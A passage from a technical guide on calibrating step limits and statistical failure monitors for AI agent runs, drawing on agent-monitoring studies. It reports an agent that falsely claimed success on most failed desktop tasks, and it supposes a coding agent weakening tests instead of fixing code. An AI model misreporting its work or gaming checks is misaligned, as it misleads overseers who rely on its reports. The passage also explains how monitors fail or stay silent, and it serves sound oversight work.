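The last column is close to 3/α. At these minimum sizes the limit equals the longest reference run, so a single unusually long run of 950 steps would raise it to 950. If the engineer sets the limit at the second-longest run instead, they need 46 runs for a rate of 10% and 93 for a rate of 5%.

The runs must also be independent. Ten attempts at the same bug mostly reflect how hard that bug is, so 60 runs on six bugs are worth far fewer than 60 independent runs. In a test on a business web application, Gao therefore counted groups of related runs instead of single runs. Gao had only 23 groups for calibration, fewer than the 29 needed even for a false-alarm rate of 10%, so the monitor stayed off. Gao did not report the lack of false alarms as a success, since a monitor that is off cannot raise any.

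These numbers apply to each row of the table of limits. A team with 12 task types needs at least 708 successful runs to certify a 5% rate for each type with 95% confidence.

### Checking at every step

The calibration above correctly treats each run as a single test, even though a monitor compares the step count with the limit at every step. The step count only rises, so it exceeds the limit at some point in the run if and only if the final count does. The same is true of limits on total tokens and elapsed time.

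A score that can fall needs more care. Suppose a monitor tracks how many of the last 20 tool calls repeated an earlier one, and the engineer picks a threshold that 5% of successful runs exceed at any given step. Each check adds another chance of a false alarm. If the checks were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a successful run would be 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or 40%, after ten checks and 64% after twenty. Real scores at neighbouring steps are related, so the chance after ten checks could be anywhere from 5% to 50%.

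The simplest remedy is to record the highest score each successful reference run reached and apply the conformal rule or Learn-then-Test to those maxima. A new run triggers the alarm at some step exactly when its maximum score exceeds the threshold, so calibrating on the maxima accounts for every check in the run. A step limit is a special case in which the maximum is the length of the run.

*Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) calls this method simple but conservative. If successful agents usually repeat many calls in their first few steps, while they explore, the threshold has to be higher than that early peak. A lower score at step 30 then isn't flagged, even if no successful run scores so high at that stage. The robot monitor in *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) varies the threshold over time instead. It takes the average score of successful runs at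 each step and adds a margin that depends on how much their scores usually differ. Short runs have no scores for the later steps, so the method repeats their last score until all runs have the same length.

### Adding up small signs of trouble

A threshold on the score itself reacts to one extreme step, but an agent in difficulty may instead take many steps that are each slightly unusual. CUSUM, short for "cumulative sum", is a method from 1954 that adds such signs up. Kumar and colleagues use it in this form:

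W₀ = 0, Wₜ = max(0, Wₜ₋₁ + Sₜ − k), with k = 0.5

Here Sₜ says how unusual step t is compared with steps in successful runs. It combines six signals, among them the number of tokens the model wrote, how new the screen looks and how often its reasoning contains phrases such as "not working". The allowance k keeps ordinary variation from adding up. With invented scores and an alarm threshold of 1.5, four steps might go like this:

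| Step | Sₜ | Calculation | Wₜ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | max(0, 0 + 0.2 − 0.5) | 0 |
| 2 | 1.5 | max(0, 0 + 1.5 − 0.5) | 1.0 |
| 3 | 1.1 | max(0, 1.0 + 1.1 − 0.5) | 1.6 |
| 4 | −0.3 | max(0, 1.6 − 0.3 − 0.5) | 0.8 |

The alarm goes off at step 3. The sum never drops below zero, so a long smooth stretch cannot hide later trouble.

W can fall, so its threshold has to allow for repeated checks. Kumar and colleagues calibrate it with Learn-then-Test on whole successful runs. They get thresholds of 42.7, 17.0 and 5.5 for false-alarm rates of 5%, 10% and 20%. A run that scores 1.5 at every step adds 1 to the sum per step, so it sets off the 10% alarm at step 17.

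They learn what an ordinary step looks like from one set of successful runs and choose the threshold on another. If the same runs were used for both, they would look more ordinary than new runs do, and the threshold would be too low. To check the guarantee, they randomly divided the 290 successes 200 times into parts for learning, choosing the threshold and testing. The false-alarm rate in the test part exceeded its target in 2.0%, 4.5% and 6.5% of the divisions for the three target rates. The guarantee allows 5%, and the rate in a small test part can exceed the target by chance even when the true rate does not, so these results are about as good as one could expect.

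### Test martingales

Another method gets its threshold from the theory of betting. A test martingale is a quantity M that starts at 1, is never negative and behaves like a gambler's money in a fair game. As long as the run is normal, the expected value of M after the next step equals its present value, whatever has happened so far. By Ville's inequality, the probability that M ever reaches 1/α in a normal run is at most α. To keep the false alarm rate to at most 5% of normal runs, the monitor raises an alarm when M reaches 20. This works because a gambler who starts with 1 and stops on reaching 20 still has 1 on average, and the average would be higher if more than one gambler in 20 got that far.

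For example, suppose a step repeats an earlier call with probability 0.1 in successful runs and 0.4 in failed ones, independently of the other steps. The monitor multiplies M by 0.4/0.1 = 4 after a repeat and by 0.6/0.9 = 2/3 after any other step. In a successful run the expected factor is 0.1 × 4 + 0.9 × 2/3 = 1, so the game is fair. If the agent repeats a call, makes a new one and then repeats two more, M becomes 4, 2.7, 10.7 and then 42.7. The alarm goes off at the third step for α = 0.10 and at the fourth for α = 0.05.

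The guarantee holds for any number of checks and any length of run. It also holds for games that are worse than fair. *Calibration-Free Early Stopping for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via E-processes* (2026) defines a test supermartingale, whose expected next value is no higher than its present value, and an e-process, whose expected value is at most 1 whenever the monitor stops. Ville's inequality applies to both.

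The weak point is the probabilities, which must be estimated from past runs. If successful runs actually repeat a call in 20% of steps, the expected factor is 1.33 and M tends to grow even in successful runs. Sadhuka and colleagues train a classifier for each step to estimate how much more likely the scores so far are in a failed run than in a successful one. As well as using 1/α, they calibrate a threshold on the highest value of M in successful runs. Schirmer and colleagues tested both versions on mathematical reasoning. The version that relied on Ville's inequality exceeded the permitted false-alarm rates of 5% and 10% for one of the two models, while the calibrated version stayed within them. Kumar and colleagues built a martingale that did stay within its bound, with a false-alarm rate of 9.7% when 10% was permitted.

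Sadhuka and colleagues found that their method caught more failures than a simple calibrated threshold, but Schirmer and colleagues found the two about equal. A team that already has a few hundred reference runs can reasonably start with the simple threshold.

### Testing a whole fleet

Some contracts limit the share of runs that may pass a given step, such as "at most 5% of runs may go past step 40". The monitor counts these longer runs, and a statistical test then shows whether the count is compatible with a true rate of 5%.

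Suppose 16 of 200 runs went past the limit, or 8%. If the true rate were exactly 5% and the runs were independent, the probability of 16 or more would be

Σᵢ₌₁₆²⁰⁰ C(200, i) 0.05ⁱ 0.95²⁰⁰⁻ⁱ = 0.044.

This probability is below 0.05, so by the usual standard the fleet has broken the contract. Fifteen long runs would not have been enough, since the probability of 15 or more is 0.078. If the true rate were 10%, the test would detect the breach about 86% of the time.

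The earlier quota of 10 long runs in every 200 is much stricter than the test, though the two look similar. A fleet whose true rate of long runs is exactly 5% exceeds the quota in 42% of batches of 200. The quota suits a team that has to pay for every long run, while the test suits a team that wants to know whether its agents have changed.

Sixteen or more long runs in 200 show that the rate is above 5%, and four or fewer show that it is below. A count from 5 to 15 doesn't establish either, so the contract should say whether the fleet passes in that case.

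The contract should also specify which runs count. A limit calibrated on successful runs will be exceeded more often across all runs, because failed runs tend to be longer. If the limit has a 5% false-alarm rate on successful runs, a fifth of all runs fail, and half of the failed runs exceed the limit, then 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 50% = 14% of all runs exceed it. The figure of 0.044 no longer applies if one broken tool lengthens a dozen runs on the same afternoon, because those runs are not independent.

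Repeating the test after every run brings back the problem of repeated checks. A team can handle this with a martingale that updates after each run instead of each step. To tell a 10% rate of long runs from a 5% rate, the team multiplies M by 0.10/0.05 = 2 after each long run and by 0.90/0.95 = 0.947 after any other run, and raises an alarm when M reaches 20.

### How calibration fails

A threshold most often fails because new runs stop resembling the reference runs. For example, Kumar and colleagues saw the false-alarm rate triple after they changed the planning model. Their monitor's scores were still somewhat useful for telling failed runs from successful ones. The probability that a failed run scored higher than a successful one fell from 0.83 to 0.72, where 0.5 is chance. But the old threshold no longer kept false alarms to the promised rate, and they advise recalibrating on successful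 runs whenever the setup changes.

A threshold can fail when the tasks change, even if the agent stays the same. Gao used 100 cases of safe behaviour to calibrate an alarm to a false-alarm rate of at most 10%, then tested it on other tasks from the same benchmark. It raised false alarms in 14 of 75 cases (18.7%). Gao calculated that chance would produce such a result less than 0.2% of the time, after allowing for uncertainty in the threshold.

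Research on robots supports the same conclusion. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* predicts that its thresholds will transfer to new tasks because successful runs have similar scores there. Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models via Calibrated Latent Probing*, measured how often such thresholds transfer. They used Learn-then-Test to certify two targets together, one for false alarms and one for early detection. On familiar tasks, their thresholds met both targets in every repetition of the experiment. On new tasks, they met the false-alarm target in 40% to 86% of repetitions, while older methods met it in at most 21%.

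However, a false-alarm rate can exceed the target by chance even when the method works. In *PrefixGuard*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained monitors to predict failure and used the conformal rule to set their thresholds for a target false-alarm rate of 10%. On τ²-Bench, the customer-service benchmark, the average false-alarm rates were between 10.8% and 13.1%. Calibration and test each used 718 successful runs, so chance alone often produces a difference of one or two percentage points, and only the highest of these rates looks suspicious.

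The opposite failure is an alarm that never goes off. Huang and colleagues also built simpler monitors that assign each moment of a run to one of a few states, each with a fixed risk score. Of 48 such monitors, 25 never raised an alarm on any test run, because too many runs tied for the top score. On WebArena, a benchmark of tasks on websites, a related set of monitors was calibrated on 136 successful runs. The conformal rule sets the threshold at the 124th-lowest score, so at most 12 of those runs may exceed it. But in every one of those monitors, at least 15 successful runs passed through the riskiest state and shared the top score. The threshold therefore equaled the top score, and no run could exceed it.

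Such a monitor has a false-alarm rate of zero, which can be mistaken for good performance. Finer scores help. On another benchmark, allowing roughly ten times as many states reduced the number of silent monitors from 13 of 24 to one. A step limit can also fail to raise any alarms if more than a tenth of the successful reference runs ended exactly at an old cap, since the 10% limit then equals the cap.

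### When to recalibrate

A change to the model, harness version, tools, instructions, mix of tasks or definition of a step should trigger recalibration before any data comes in. The software can record all of these with each run and mark the old limit as expired when one of them changes. Until there are enough new reference runs, the task type is in the same position as one with none.

Other changes show up only in the alarms, so the team should keep counting how many successful runs set them off. How many is too many depends on the size of the reference set. Suppose 16 of the next 200 successful runs exceed the 95-step limit, which the conformal rule gave for a rate of 5%. If the true rate were exactly 5%, the probability that 16 or more would exceed it is 4.4%. But the limit came from only 19 runs and may have been too low from the start. Including that uncertainty raises the probability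 to 22%, so the result is no reason to think the agent has changed. A small reference set therefore also makes later changes harder to detect.

Too few alarms are also a reason to recalibrate. If the true false-alarm rate were 5%, there would be less than a 5% chance of 59 successful runs in a row without an alarm. A streak that long may mean that the limit is too lenient or the alarm is broken.

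The old limit must not restrict the new reference runs. If the software ends every run that reaches the limit, all later successful runs will be shorter than the limit. If the engineer sets each new limit to cut off the longest 10% of those runs, then after five calibrations the limit has fallen from the 90th percentile of the original lengths to the 59th. To prevent this, the software can let a random sample of runs continue past the soft limit to the hard one, and the engineer can calibrate on that sample.

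## What an overlong run tells you

When a bug-fixing run passes its limit of 40 steps, its owner will probably suspect that it is failing. The reasoning goes like this:

1. Failed runs tend to be longer than successful ones.
2. This run is long for its kind.
3. So this run is probably failing.

Even a well-calibrated limit doesn't establish that an overlong run is likely to fail, because calibration doesn't show how many failed runs exceed the limit. If failed runs were no longer than successful ones, exceeding the limit would not be evidence of failure.

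### Are failed runs longer?

For most agents, failed runs are longer than successful ones. *Beyond Resolution Rates* (Mehtiyev and Assunção, 2026) compared 9,374 runs by 19 coding agents on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. Failed runs were longer on average for every agent, by between 14% and 112%. Majgaonkar and colleagues found gaps of 13% to 83% for the three agents they studied. The gap was smallest for SWE-agent, whose successful runs were the longest. For an agent like that, a limit of twice the typical length would probably miss most failures.

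The size of the gap depends partly on the cap. In Kumar and colleagues' tests of desktop agents, the cap cut off more than half of the weaker agent's failed runs. With a higher cap, that agent's failures would have looked even longer. The stronger agent reached the cap in only six of its 71 failures. It usually stopped on its own and reported that it had finished.

Stopping rules can even make failed runs shorter than successful ones. *AgentProcessBench* (2026), a collection of 1,000 runs from four benchmarks, found that failed runs were longer on three of them but shorter on BFCL, a test of tool calling. A BFCL round ends as soon as the model does anything other than call a tool, so an agent that stops calling tools too early fails quickly.

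### Hard task or failing run?

Agents take longer on harder tasks, even when they solve them, and fail them more often. So failed runs might be longer only because more of them are attempts at hard tasks. All 19 agents in Mehtiyev and Assunção's study took more steps on tasks that fewer agents solved. But when the researchers compared different agents on the same task, successful runs were longer. On the 416 tasks that some agents solved and others didn't, successful runs averaged 44.0 steps and failed ones 39.6.

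That comparison is also flawed, because the agents that succeed may be more thorough. A fair test needs repeated attempts at the same task by the same agent. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) reports this test on several large collections of runs.

They measured prediction by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots recall against the false-alarm rate at every threshold. The area equals the probability that a randomly chosen failed run scores higher than a randomly chosen successful one, counting ties as half. Perfect ranking gives 1 and guessing gives 0.5. For example, suppose two failed runs took 30 and 50 steps, and three successful ones took 10, 20 and 40. The failed run is longer in five of the six pairs, so length has an AUROC of 0.83.

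A high AUROC can come entirely from differences in task difficulty. In one example from the study, an agent tried two tasks ten times each, solving the first nine times and the second once. A predictor that gives every run of the first task a risk of 0.1 and every run of the second a risk of 0.9 has an AUROC of 0.90 over all 20 runs. But it uses no information from the runs themselves, and its AUROC within either task is 0.5. This problem is nearly impossible to notice in large benchmarks, because fewer than one pair of runs in a thousand comes from the same task.

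The next table shows how well a predictor did on SWE-agent runs with three Llama 3 models. The predictor used features of the first few turns of each run, including message lengths, errors and repetition.

| Turns observed | AUROC, all tasks together | AUROC, same task and model |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.64 | 0.52 |
| 5 | 0.69 | 0.54 |
| 10 | 0.72 | 0.60 |
| 20 | 0.75 | 0.65 |

For OpenHands with a stronger model, Qwen3-Coder-480B, the figure for the same task stayed between 0.49 and 0.50 up to turn 20. These results cover the early part of a run, and the signal may be stronger by step 40.

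The two premises therefore work against each other. Failed runs are longer mainly when tasks of different difficulty are mixed together. But calling a run "long for its kind" compares it with runs on similar tasks, and the more similar the tasks, the weaker the link between length and failure. A long run may still be likely to fail because its task is hard, but then a second attempt would probably fail too.

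### From length to probability

Bayes' theorem shows how much a long run should change the owner's mind. Take again the agent that alternates between editing a file and running the tests. Suppose that 10% of its runs are stuck for good, and that in the others each edit-test cycle succeeds with probability 0.25. After n failed cycles, the probability that the run is stuck is

P(stuck) = 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.75ⁿ).

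| Failed cycles | Probability that the run is stuck |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10% |
| 4 | 26% |
| 8 | 53% |
| 12 | 78% |
| 16 | 92% |

After eight failed cycles, or 16 steps, the run is slightly more likely to be stuck than not. The chance that its next test passes has fallen from 22.5% at the start to 12%.

These results depend heavily on how many runs get stuck and how often a sound run passes each test, which an engineer rarely knows. If only 1% of runs get stuck, the probability that a run is stuck after eight failed cycles is 9% instead of 53%. If the share of stuck runs is unchanged but the bug is so hard that a sound run passes each test with probability 0.1, the probability is 21%.

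### Length as a predictor on the desktop

Kumar and colleagues' study provides real data for the same calculation. Their main agent succeeded on 290 of 361 desktop tasks and failed on 71. In 64 of the failures, it claimed success at the end, and 61 of those claims mentioned no obstacle. The agent had a tool for declaring failure but never used it in about 9,100 model calls. It acknowledged problems more openly in its reasoning. In one failed run, it wrote "Wait, I've been going in circles" in its reasoning but later reported that the task was done.

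Because the agent's reports were unreliable, the researchers looked for signs of failure in its behaviour. They scored each finished run on several signals and combined eight of these signals in their monitor, CURA.

| Signal | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Tokens the model wrote | 0.802 |
| How often the reasoning contains phrases such as "not working" | 0.760 |
| Number of steps | 0.702 |
| How often the agent announces a change but repeats a recent action | 0.686 |
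| CURA's eight signals combined | 0.828 |

The combined score beat the token count by 0.026, which is not statistically significant (p = 0.10). In a stricter test, where the researchers refitted the whole monitor without the runs it was about to score, the combined score reached 0.802, the same as tokens alone. For a finished run, counting tokens works about as well as the combined score. The step count is a weaker signal, probably because the commands the agent runs and the files it reads between mouse and keyboard actions add tokens but not steps.

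Some of this predictive power must come from task difficulty, since the agent tried each task only once. Before its first desktop action, the agent checks whether the task is feasible. A score based on this check alone, including how many tokens it used, reached an AUROC of 0.69, almost as high as that of the finished run's step count.

### What a 40-step alarm catches

Nobody knows a run's final length while it is still going, so a high AUROC for finished runs doesn't guarantee a useful alarm. Kumar and colleagues therefore also tested plain step limits as live alarms, calibrated for three false-alarm rates. The counts below are calculated from their percentages.

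| Allowed false-alarm rate | Limit | Failed runs caught (of 71) | Successful runs flagged (of 290) | Share of alarms that were failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 74 steps | 13 | 8 | 62% |
| 10% | 40 steps | 24 | 20 | 55% |
| 20% | 26 steps | 33 | 42 | 44% |

The 40-step limit flagged 34% of the failed runs. It raised 44 alarms, of which 24 (about 55%) were for failed runs and 20 were for sound ones.

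The share also depends on how often the agent fails. If r is the recall, a the actual false-alarm rate and f the share of all runs that fail, the share of correct alarms is

rf / (rf + a(1 − f)).

Here f is about 20%. If an agent failed in 5% of runs, only 20% of alarms would be correct at the same recall and false-alarm rate. A team that improves its agent should expect a smaller share of its length alarms to be correct, even if the false-alarm rate stays the same.

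The lack of an alarm is weak evidence too. Of the 317 runs that the 40-step limit did not flag, 47 (15%) failed, which is not much below the overall failure rate of 20%.

CURA did somewhat better than the step limits as a live alarm. It caught 41% of failures at the 10% setting and 56% at the 20% setting, compared with 34% and 47% for the step limits. The difference at the 10% setting is only about five runs out of 71, so it could be much smaller in another sample. An alarm that added up unusually high token use caught 34% and 38%. At the 10% setting, CURA's alarm came a median of 31 steps before the end of the failed runs it caught.

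### Quick, quiet failures

Half of the failed runs took 23 steps or fewer, so a 40-step limit could not have caught them. CURA can raise an alarm earlier, but only if a run shows signs of trouble, and some failures show none. It caught 61% of the 28 failures that involved several applications, where the agent often struggled for a long time. It caught only two of nine failures in the web browser, and none of the five in the document editor and the media player. The runs it missed typically ended quickly, with little repetition, and the agent confidently claimed success.

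In one document-editing task, the agent's plan contained wrong assumptions about the required style. The agent carried the plan out correctly and would have scored 0.29 out of 1. When the researchers supplied the right content, the same agent scored 0.99 in 32 steps. Nothing in its behaviour distinguished the two runs, so only a check of the plan or the result could have found the error.

Run length is still useful for judging an agent's claim that it has finished. Claims made within ten steps were right 88% of the time, compared with 41% for claims made after more than 50 steps. A team that can't check every result by hand should start with the long runs but still check some short ones.

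### Loops and repetition

An agent stuck in a loop can run for a long time without getting closer to finishing its task. Kumar and colleagues read the six failed runs that had reached the cap and found loops in four. In three of these, the agent reopened the same spreadsheet wizard about every 15 steps and tried macros and scripts in between. In the fourth, it typed the same piece of code into a console five times. In the other two runs, the agent was still making progress when the cap stopped it.

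The researchers then wrote a rule to detect such loops. It flags a run if the same sequence of three actions occurs at least three times over more than 40 steps, and at most eight of the last 20 actions are new. Its results matched their own reading on 12 of 15 long runs. The rule flagged legitimate repetitive work, such as formatting table cells one at a time. It also missed loops in which the agent rotated through different wrong approaches, because no sequence of actions recurred.

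Repetition is a better sign of failure in some agents than in others. The rate of repeated actions alone had an AUROC of 0.746 for the weaker desktop agent, but repetition was not among the best signals for the stronger one. RepairAgent repeated itself about twice as often in failed runs as in successful ones, which makes repetition a useful but far from conclusive sign. *Capable but Unreliable* (2026) found that agents tried the same tool again after an error about 47% of the time, whether or not the run eventually succeeded.

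Kumar and colleagues conclude that a loop detector needs a sign of progress, such as a completed milestone or a changed file. This supports the earlier rule against eight steps in a row without new information or a file change. An agent that formats a hundred cells complies because it changes the file each time. But an agent that makes one wrong edit after another also complies, so this rule would miss it too. A stricter rule could require progress on the task itself, such as fewer failing tests, though a run that is going well may also take many steps without such progress.

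### Warnings that come in time

An alarm is more useful if it comes long before the run ends, so Huang and colleagues designed their monitor, PrefixGuard, to warn early. They train it on the contents of past runs, labelled only by whether each run succeeded. After each step, it estimates the probability that the run will fail within a chosen number of steps, such as three, or at any later time.

The table shows its results with a threshold calibrated for a 10% false-alarm rate. Lead is the share of a failed run that remains when the alarm comes, averaged over all failed runs, with missed failures counted as zero. SkillsBench tests agents on varied practical tasks, and TerminalBench tests them on command-line work.

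| Benchmark | Average run (steps) | Recall, next 3 steps | Lead, next 3 steps | Recall, any later time | Lead, any later time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena | 9.3 | 51.4% | 3.5% | 65.7% | 40.1% |
| τ²-Bench | 15.5 | 99.7% | 16.5% | 87.8% | 55.3% |
| SkillsBench | 32.4 | 74.1% | 5.9% | 69.6% | 56.0% |
| TerminalBench | 36.9 | 96.4% | 22.4% | 87.9% | 62.3% |

In a run of 20 steps, a lead of 16.5% is about three steps. Predicting whether the run will fail at any later time gives much earlier alarms but lowers recall somewhat on three of the benchmarks.

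A monitor that catches most failed runs is of little use if its warnings come just before the end. Huang and colleagues compared PrefixGuard with PCA, a statistical method used here to look for unusual mixes of actions. PCA caught every failed run on three benchmarks, but its lead was only 4% to 8% of the run, or about one step in 20. A neural network that read only the name and status of each tool call caught 99% of failures on TerminalBench, but its lead there was under 3% for the finite horizons. These monitors probably recognise how failed runs end, which is too late to save much work. Using a general language model mostly worked less well than training a monitor on past runs. When the researchers asked DeepSeek-V4-Pro to estimate the risk of failure within three steps, it ranked the dangerous moments less well than PCA on three of the four benchmarks.

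PrefixGuard's early alarms may partly reflect task difficulty. Every task in the test data also occurred in the training data, so the monitor could have learned which tasks usually fail. On TerminalBench, when it predicted failure at any later time, it caught failures with an average of about 70% of the run remaining. That early in a run, the monitor may have little evidence besides the difficulty of the task. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues examined 10,832 runs from τ²-Bench, the same number that Huang and colleagues used for PrefixGuard. A predictor given only the outcomes of other attempts at the same task reached a median AUROC of 0.86 across 18 groups of runs. Huang and colleagues did not measure how well PrefixGuard works on new tasks.

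### The right result by a bad path

Calibration counts every alarm on a successful run as false. But some of those runs went badly, even though the result was right. *Failure as a Process* (2026) mentions research on "Lucky Passes", in which a coding agent succeeds through brittle trial and error. An owner who pays for each step may want to know about such runs.

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *TrajAD*, trained a model to find such problems in a trace. One category is inefficiency, in which the agent completes the task but takes redundant steps. Another includes runs that continue after the task is finished. The researchers took about 32,000 good runs, inserted an error or a detour into a copy of each, and had a language model write the rest of the altered run. Without special training, Qwen3-4B, a small general model, recognised 69% of the problems but pinpointed the faulty step in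 only 6% of cases. After training, those figures rose to 82% and 54%. In one household task, the untrained model missed that an agent had cleaned the same object twice, because the agent still reached its goal.

These results may not carry over to natural runs, where detours are less obvious than the inserted ones. *TrajAD* also defines inefficiency too strictly, counting a run as inefficient if any shorter run would have achieved the same outcome. By that standard, the four-step run that fixed `auth.ts` was inefficient, because the agent could have skipped the first test run. Few sensible runs would pass, since an agent often can't tell that a step is unnecessary until it has taken it.

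Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *OpenClawBench*, studied problems that arose naturally. They collected 31,264 runs on BFCL tasks by agents built with OpenClaw, an agent framework, using six models. Of the 31,135 runs that passed the benchmark's check, 2,904 (9.3%) still had a problem along the way. The researchers distinguish five types:

- The agent pressed on although it had seen signs that it lacked a needed capability.
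- It changed something before resolving an important ambiguity.
- It committed itself on weak evidence.
- It wrote to an outside system before checking enough.
- It ignored errors and went on to riskier actions.

The 9.3% figure is a rough estimate, because a language model assigned the labels. On a sample of 300 runs, such labels agreed with human judgement 93.3% of the time. But 275 of those runs were normal, so labelling every run as normal would have given 91.7% agreement. The two human labellers also disagreed with each other on 22 runs.

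Models not trained for this task raised far too many alarms in this study. GPT-5.4 flagged 42% of the test runs, though only 15% had a problem according to the labels. GPT-5.4 and a smaller model that the researchers trained for the task each found 81% of the problems, but only 29% of GPT-5.4's alarms were correct, compared with 66% of the smaller model's.

A step limit would detect few of these five problems, because none of them requires a long run, and in three of them the agent acted too soon.

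### Is a lower limit needed?

An unusually short run may have skipped necessary work. An engineer could calibrate a lower limit in the same way as an upper one. The shortest of the 19 bug-fixing runs took nine steps, so there is at most a 1 in 20 chance that the next successful run of that kind will be shorter. But both limits can raise false alarms. To keep the total false-alarm rate at 10%, the engineer would have to allow each limit 5%, which raises the upper limit from 58 steps to 95. The lower limit also gives no warning until the run has ended.

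The desktop data offer little support for a lower limit. Half of the successful runs took ten steps or fewer, and the agent's claims of success were more reliable after short runs than after long ones. In 20 of the runs, the agent correctly refused an impossible task within a single step, and a lower limit of even two steps would have flagged all of them. There is a better case for a lower limit where an agent can fail by stopping too early, as on BFCL.

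Mehtiyev and Assunção found that what a coding agent does matters more than how long it takes. Two agents each took 32 steps on the same task. One read the code first and succeeded after several failed fixes, while the other edited the code in its first step and never recovered. Across the 19 agents studied, those that waited longer before their first edit succeeded more often (a rank correlation of 0.68), as did those that spent more of their steps on tests and other checks (0.50). There were exceptions, including one agent that solved 78% of the tasks with almost no checking.

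These correlations compare agents, not runs. Each agent tended to behave similarly on easy and hard tasks, and the agents that edited immediately mostly used older, weaker models. Early editing may therefore indicate a weak model, and may not predict which of a given agent's runs will fail.

Requiring the work itself is better than requiring a minimum number of steps. A contract can require a coding agent to read a file before editing it and to run the tests after its last edit. An agent can't satisfy these rules by adding idle steps, as it could with a minimum length. These rules also catch runs of ordinary length in which the agent left something out, as when the code-reading agent answered from memory.

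Some shortcuts don't make a run shorter. If the agent in the `auth.ts` example weakened the tests instead of fixing the code, it would still take four steps. Any length limit that allows the real fix would also allow this shortcut, but the shortcut would break the rule that `auth.test.ts` must stay unchanged.

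## What to do when a limit is passed

When a run passes its soft limit, the owner can't tell whether it is failing. In the desktop study by Kumar and colleagues, only 55% of the alarms at 40 steps came from runs that later failed. Any automatic response will also affect runs that would have succeeded, so it has to help the failing runs more than it harms the others.

Here are seven responses, from the mildest to the most forceful:

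| Response | What happens | Cost if the run was sound |
|---|---|---|
| Record | The monitor logs the breach and the run continues | The time of whoever reads the log |
| Tell the agent | The software adds a message that the run is unusually long | A few tokens, and the risk that the agent abandons a good approach |
| Re-prompt | The software discards the agent's latest output and has the model try again with a correction | One model call, and perhaps a good step |
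| Require a progress report | The agent must account for its progress before it continues | About one step |
| Ask a person | The run pauses until somebody decides | The person's time and the delay |
| Hand over | A stronger model corrects the agent or takes over the task | The stronger model's price, and the risk that it undoes sound work |
| Stop | The software ends the run | The whole result |

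Recording breaches without acting on them is a sensible way to start, because developers can see how often the alarm is false before a false alarm can do any damage. Bhardwaj's software only reports a soft breach unless the developer has written a corrective action.

A progress report takes little effort to produce, but an agent that wrongly believes it has succeeded will write a reassuring one. The contract should therefore require facts that a program can check, such as which tests still fail. AWS's *AGENTSUS01-BP05 Adopt specification-driven tasks for frontier agents and long-running workflows* similarly recommends planned checkpoints after each major phase, where the run pauses and an evaluation of its progress informs the decision to continue, modify or end it.

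Asking a person takes a lot of their time when there are many runs. At the alarm rate of the 40-step limit in the desktop study, a team with 1,000 runs a day would have to answer about 120 alarms a day, 55 of them for sound runs.

### Choosing by expected cost

Let q be the probability that a run will fail if nobody intervenes, given that the alarm has gone off. A response rescues a failing run with probability r and ruins a sound one with probability d. If a successful result is worth V and the response itself costs c, the expected gain is

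qrV − (1 − q)dV − c.

The engineer should choose the response with the highest gain. Recording has almost no cost and doesn't change the run, so its gain is about zero, and it is the right choice when every other response has a negative gain. Stopping has r = 0 and d = 1, but its cost is negative because it saves what the remaining steps would have cost.

If c is negligible, a response helps only when q > d/(r + d). *The Intervention Paradox* (Vasudev, Russak and colleagues, 2026) derives the same condition for whole sets of tasks, with the agent's ordinary failure rate in place of q.

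Suppose a correct bug fix is worth $20, q is 0.55 and the rest of the run would cost $1. With invented values for the responses, the rule gives:

| Response | r | d | c | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Record | 0 | 0 | $0 | $0 |
| Tell the agent | 0.05 | 0.03 | $0.02 | $0.26 |
| Ask a person | 0.40 | 0.01 | $6 | −$1.69 |
| Hand over | 0.30 | 0.10 | $1 | $1.40 |
| Stop | 0 | 1 | −$1 | −$8.00 |

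Handing over is the best choice here. For a fix worth $200, asking a person is better (a gain of $37, against $23 for handing over), and for a fix worth $1, stopping is the only response with a positive gain. The best response also depends on how often the agent fails. If the agent improves until only 20% of alarms are correct, every response in the table except recording loses money on a $20 fix. A team should therefore review its responses as well as its threshold whenever it changes the model.

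Finding r and d is the hard part. Vasudev and colleagues recommend a pilot of 50 to 100 tasks, run with and without the intervention. In one of their pilots, on the household simulator ALFWorld, they estimated r at 12% and d at 56%, so the intervention would help only if the agent failed more than 82% of the time. The agent failed 89% of the time, and the intervention did help slightly. But the agent solved only about five of the 50 tasks per pass, so the estimate of d is uncertain.

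### When warnings do harm

Vasudev and colleagues trained a small model to predict failure from a partial run, and it achieved an AUROC of 0.94. When the model predicted failure, the software either warned the agent or undid its last action and let it try again.

On HotPotQA, a set of questions that require several lookups, neither response did better than leaving the agent alone. The warning lowered GLM-4.7's success rate from 70% to 67% and MiniMax-M2.1's from 64% to 37%. A more detailed warning, written by the agent's own model, did less harm to one model but lowered MiniMax-M2.1's success rate to 25%. On ALFWorld, the agents usually failed anyway, so intervening could do little harm, and the best result was a gain of 2.8 percentage points.

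The study also tested whether the timing of the interventions mattered. Qwen-3-8B answered 57% of the questions correctly without a monitor. Its accuracy fell to 51% when the software undid actions at moments chosen by the failure predictor, and to 49% when the software undid about as many at random moments. Interrupting the agent at all therefore caused most of the harm, and good prediction prevented little of it.

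Nearly all the damage occurred in the first two steps, when the agent often already had the right answer and an interruption made it change course. A step limit of 40 can't cause that harm. Allowing interventions only after step 5 gave 53%, still below the unmonitored rate. But these agents were limited to 15 actions, so the results may not apply to long coding runs.

### Corrections for coding agents

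Coding agents have responded better to correction. *Wink* (Nanda, Khan and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor at Meta that checks agents for loops, failed tool calls and departures from the user's instructions. It works in the background, so the agent never waits for it. When it finds a problem, it adds a correction to the agent's input.

A language model judged that agents recovered in 91% of the runs with one correction and 79% of those with several. It counted an agent as recovered if the problem did not return within 15 steps and the agent made progress, whether or not the agent completed the task. The corrections may not have caused these recoveries. In a separate experiment on live sessions, the monitor found a problem in 18.6% of its checks when it sent no corrections and 15.1% when it did. The corrections reduced the rate of problems by only about a fifth, which suggests that many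 agents would have recovered anyway.

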